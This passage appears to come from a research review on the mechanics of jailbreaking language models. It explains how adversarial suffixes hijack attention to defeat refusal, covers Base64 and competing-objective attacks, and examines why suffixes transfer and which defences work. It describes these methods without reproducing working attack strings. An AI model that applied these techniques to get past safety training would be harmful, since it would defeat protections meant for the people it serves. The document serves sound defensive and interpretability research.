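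Later work complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes the direction for refusing a request from the direction for recognising that it is harmful. The two diverge in some layers, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

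Arditi and colleagues also tested one jailbreak suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, with 128 harmful requests. The refusal signal stayed strong when they added random tokens to a request, but fell to about the level of a harmless request when they added the suffix. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attended to the request, but their attention shifted to the suffix when it was present. One suffix on one model is little evidence, but a much larger study found a similar pattern.

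### From the suffix to the answer

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They combined 1,200 machine-made suffixes with 741 harmful requests. Although each suffix had been made for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

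To find out how the suffixes affect the answer, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking it from the suffix to the template tokens consistently brought the refusal back, while blocking it from the suffix to the answer did so only occasionally.

The suffix does more than make the model begin with a word such as "Sure" and continue from there. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeing opening themselves, blocking the same route still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

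They also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These outputs contain information from both the request and the suffix, so the test shows that the state of the template tokens is usually enough for an attack to work, but not that the suffix's contribution alone is enough.

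An ordinary instruction at the end of a message can also influence the answer through the template tokens, because they are the last thing the model reads before it answers. To tell whether adversarial suffixes are special, we need to know whether they use this route differently from readable text.

### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix?

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from each part of the prompt. They added up one part's contributions and calculated how far the sum points in the same direction as the total:

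dominance = (contribution · total) / (total · total)

The dominances of all the parts add up to 1. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the total is (10, 0), the suffix contributes (8, 3) and everything else contributes (2, −3). The suffix has a dominance of 80/100, or 0.8, and the rest has 0.2. The 3 and −3 don't count because they cancel.

They compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests:

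- random characters or words
- irrelevant text, such as a historical fact
- instructions about style
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
- handwritten jailbreaks
- machine-made jailbreak suffixes

The machine-made suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In some layers they accounted for nearly all the attention output, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared.

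Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where the relationship was strongest. The trend held when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attacks that the model had refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of the model complying. But this correlation leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained.

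A model can answer a request that contributes almost nothing at this point, probably because the tokens of the answer can still attend to the request directly. If so, the template tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, and later attention supplies the subject matter.

### A separate mechanism or an extreme case?

Most of this evidence is consistent with adversarial prompts being an extreme case of an ordinary mechanism. In the test by Arditi and colleagues, the suffix acted on attention heads that normally attend to the request. Every suffix in the comparison had some dominance, and the machine-made ones had more. *Attention Slipping* (2025) also reports that different jailbreak methods shift attention away from the unsafe part of a request, across different models.

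There are two reasons for doubt. First, handwritten jailbreaks can also defeat safety training, but they had much lower dominance, so machine-made suffixes may not just be a more efficient version of the same attack. Second, dominance measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so two suffixes with a dominance of 0.9 could push the model's representation in quite different directions. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffixes amplify.

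Changing what attention heads attend to can affect refusals more than switching the heads off. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 heads associated with safety changed at most one refusal out of 39 to 50 in each of three models. Yet attacks that drew attention in the layers containing these heads away from the safety instructions made two of the models comply with about a third of harmful requests. Ablating a component may therefore fail to reveal that a prompt works by feeding different information into it.

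A more direct test would compare machine-made suffixes with the most dominant readable instructions. If both changed the model's representations of the template tokens in similar directions, the view that these suffixes are an extreme case of ordinary processing would be much better supported.

### Suffixes with harmless effects

Some suffixes that weaken safety training also have a recognisable effect on harmless requests. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) made suffixes using only harmless questions and answers. One was meant to make a model answer in verse, and the other point by point. On Llama2-7B, each produced the intended format for about 87% of harmless requests. On harmful requests, the point-by-point suffix led to harmful answers 67.8% of the time, while the verse suffix never did.

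The first result favours the general account, because a string that triggers an ordinary format defeated safety training as a side effect. The second shows that imposing a format isn't enough to defeat it. Point-by-point answers may differ from other formats because they often open with an agreeing phrase such as "Here are some ways", and jailbreak searches usually aim for that kind of opening. Zhao and colleagues could check this by removing such openings from the harmless answers and generating the suffix again.

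They also worked in the other direction, starting from harmful answers. Some of the resulting suffixes gave harmless answers a distinct style, such as frequent repetition or content about basic programming. Others had no effect that the researchers could recognise.

Two years later, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for such features inside models. They had language models write pairs of stories that contrast a concept with its opposite, such as honesty and deception, then averaged the differences between a model's representations of the two. This gave them directions for 1,036 concepts, all learned from readable text. Jailbreak suffixes shifted the model's representation just before the answer along several of these directions, including those for producing harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts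 was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

That last shift would make sense if the model processed the suffix as a kind of code. But Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large shift along one direction can come from a shift along a related direction. They also selected the largest shifts from over a thousand candidates, and a shift towards "producing harmful content" may only mean that the model is about to comply. The results are good evidence that suffixes affect features the model also uses for ordinary text, but weaker evidence of how the model interprets the suffixes.

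### Conflicting training goals

An older explanation concerns training instead of the network's components. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

Models learn to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. A readable jailbreak can ask the model to start with a harmless-looking opening that a refusal is unlikely to follow. Instruction training favours writing the opening, and the model's knowledge of ordinary text then favours continuing with an answer. When Wei and colleagues changed the requested opening to "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working, so the effect depended on what usually follows the opening.

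The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand more kinds of text than its safety training covers. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read harmful requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but didn't reliably refuse them. Gibberish suffixes may exploit a similar gap, since safety training probably contains few examples like them.

Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested. Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks were inherent to how developers trained models at the time, and that making models larger wouldn't remove the conflict between goals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a leading hypothesis and tries to refine them.

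The second cause applies only if the model can read the disguised text. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters. The models complied with 22.9% of plain harmful requests but only 0.13% of those in Base64, mostly because they misread 65.6% of the Base64 requests. One model answered a request about ransomware with the opening of *Hamlet*. Emoji and invisible characters hardly affected comprehension, and compliance stayed at 20.3% with emoji and 17.2% with invisible characters. Most of the compliance came from one model, Mistral 7B, and the study had no harmless requests for comparison. Still, the results show that unusual text doesn't automatically get past safety training.

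Attacks that exploit conflicting goals support the general account, because they rely on the model following instructions and continuing text as usual. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation are compatible with either account. The model may read the strange text normally but fail to refuse, or it may process the text in a way that bypasses the refusal signal.

### Why some suffixes transfer

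A suffix made for one request often works on others, and sometimes on other models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. For each combination of request and suffix, they measured:

- how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction
- how far the suffix pushes the representation back along that direction
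- how far the suffix moves the representation in other directions

The push away from refusal was the best overall predictor of success. With the other two measures at their averages, increasing this push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and about 37 in Llama 2. In Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in each model, which fits the finding that a strong suffix displaces the request at the template tokens.

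The refusal direction is derived from readable requests, so these results show that suffixes and ordinary text affect the same signal, but not that they do so through the same processing. Any attack that stops a model from refusing would probably weaken a signal that controls refusal, whatever happened in earlier layers.

Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen suffixes did on Llama 3.2, and Meade and colleagues had already found that transfer between models was inconsistent. Readable jailbreaks depend on accidents of a particular model's weights, and the uneven transfer might suggest that suffixes do too.

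Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. They took three pretraining runs for each of 25 data collections and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested all the models on about 3,200 readable jailbreaks and calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts worked:

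| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.98 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.81 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.78 |

Two models trained on the same data broke on many of the same readable jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.81, but random differences between training runs mattered far more than the choice of data. Even readable jailbreaks therefore exploit more than what a model learns from its data, so patchy transfer is not a sign that gibberish uses a special mechanism.

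### Do successful jailbreaks take a different path?

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared how Llama-2-7B-chat processes harmless requests and readable jailbreaks. For each prompt, they graphed which internal features influence which others. Only four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded. Success was more likely when the strength of the main paths through the graph changed more (correlation 0.46), but it had no clear relationship with how many features the jailbreak suppressed. Wagle and colleagues concluded that successful jailbreaks bypass safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

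Four successes is a very small sample, and the graphs covered only early layers. The measure also failed in a follow-up on 500 pairs of prompts about unrelated subjects. It gave exactly zero for every pair because the two prompts' graphs had too little in common to compare.

The intervention results are also negative. Switching off the three strongest new features in each successful attack didn't restore any refusals, although targeted interventions improve robustness according to the paper's abstract. The attacks' success may depend on many features, or these three may not have caused it. Even if larger studies confirmed the rerouting, that would be a reason not to treat a changed path as a sign of gibberish, because all the prompts described in the study were readable.

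### Can developers suppress the weakness?

If jailbreak suffixes exploit ordinary processing, suppressing their effect should also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a method that needs no retraining. For every prompt, it finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. The table shows results with and without this change. AlpacaEval rates answers to general requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

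| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half in every model, while the other scores fell by about two points or less. This is the best evidence that the weakness is partly separable from ordinary processing. It favours a moderate version of the special-weakness account, in which adversarial suffixes depend on very strong attention links that ordinary requests mostly don't need.

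But the method weakens the strongest links in every prompt, including harmless ones, so it restrains an ordinary mechanism instead of removing a separate one. The small losses in all six comparisons are consistent with this. More importantly, the attacks used existing suffixes, and new ones found with the suppression in place might rely on many weaker links. A comparison with weakening randomly chosen links would also help, because suffixes are fragile and any disturbance might break some of them.

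Scherbakov and colleagues did include a random comparison when they steered models back along the safety-related directions that suffixes had shifted. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1:

| Model | No steering | Random directions | Safety-related directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

In Qwen3-8B, random steering produced about a third of the improvement, so part of the effect would have come from any disturbance to the model. The rest depended on the chosen directions. In Llama, the total effect was smaller, but almost none of it came from random disturbance. The steered models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests, though this doesn't show that their answers were as good as before.

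### Filters and random changes

Developers can also check the input without changing the model. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose text is too improbable, which catches typical gibberish. It fails when an attacker's search produces fluent suffixes, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out. It can also reject legitimate input, such as error logs, source code and encoded strings.

The search account predicts this pattern, because a filter that forces attackers to use plausible text makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't remove the weakness. The filter's failure to stop fluent attacks is also evidence against the idea that suffixes work because they are strange.

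Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector is much better than chance, but a service that receives millions of harmless requests would still get many false alarms or miss many attacks. Its success, like a perplexity filter's, is weak evidence about how the attacks work, because a detector only has to find some difference between attacks and ordinary prompts.

Random-perturbation defences rely on adversarial suffixes being more fragile than plain requests. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and follows how the model responds to most of them. If each set of changes independently has a 70% chance of breaking a suffix, the suffix will break in at least three of five copies about 84% of the time, while a plain request will usually remain understandable.

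*SoK* (2025) reports that replacing a single token in a machine-made suffix can turn a harmful answer into a refusal. *Attention Slipping* links this to the model's attention, finding in tests that SmoothLLM and a related defence worked to the extent that they restored attention to the unsafe part of the request.

This success is compatible with the view that adversarial prompts exploit how models read text in general, since a suffix has fewer redundant tokens than ordinary English. For the same reason, readable jailbreaks should survive random changes better than gibberish does. The changes can also spoil legitimate requests in which every character matters, such as a line of code.

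### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data and teaches the model to refuse them. Getting the model to refuse attacks that weren't in the data is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 against known jailbreaks when Wei and colleagues tested them in 2023, but new attacks still worked on all 32 requests drawn from the companies' safety testing.

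Chang and colleagues' 2026 results for small models support the same conclusion. Their safety training included jailbreaks that people had used in practice, and they removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data. The strongest types of jailbreak still tended to work. Changing the safety data barely altered the influence of the pretraining run, which suggests that ordinary safety training doesn't erase weaknesses a model acquires earlier.

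These results suggest that the weakness is hard to separate from what the model learned in pretraining. But neither study trained a model against machine-made suffixes, searching for new ones after each round of training. That would be a much tougher test of whether the weakness can be removed, especially if the final model were also attacked with a kind of search its developers hadn't used.

*HARC* proposes a more specific change: coupling the directions for harmfulness and refusal so that detecting harm leads more reliably to refusing. This might work against attacks that suppress refusal but leave the model able to detect harm. It would protect less against a suffix that draws attention away from the request so early that the model no longer detects the harm.
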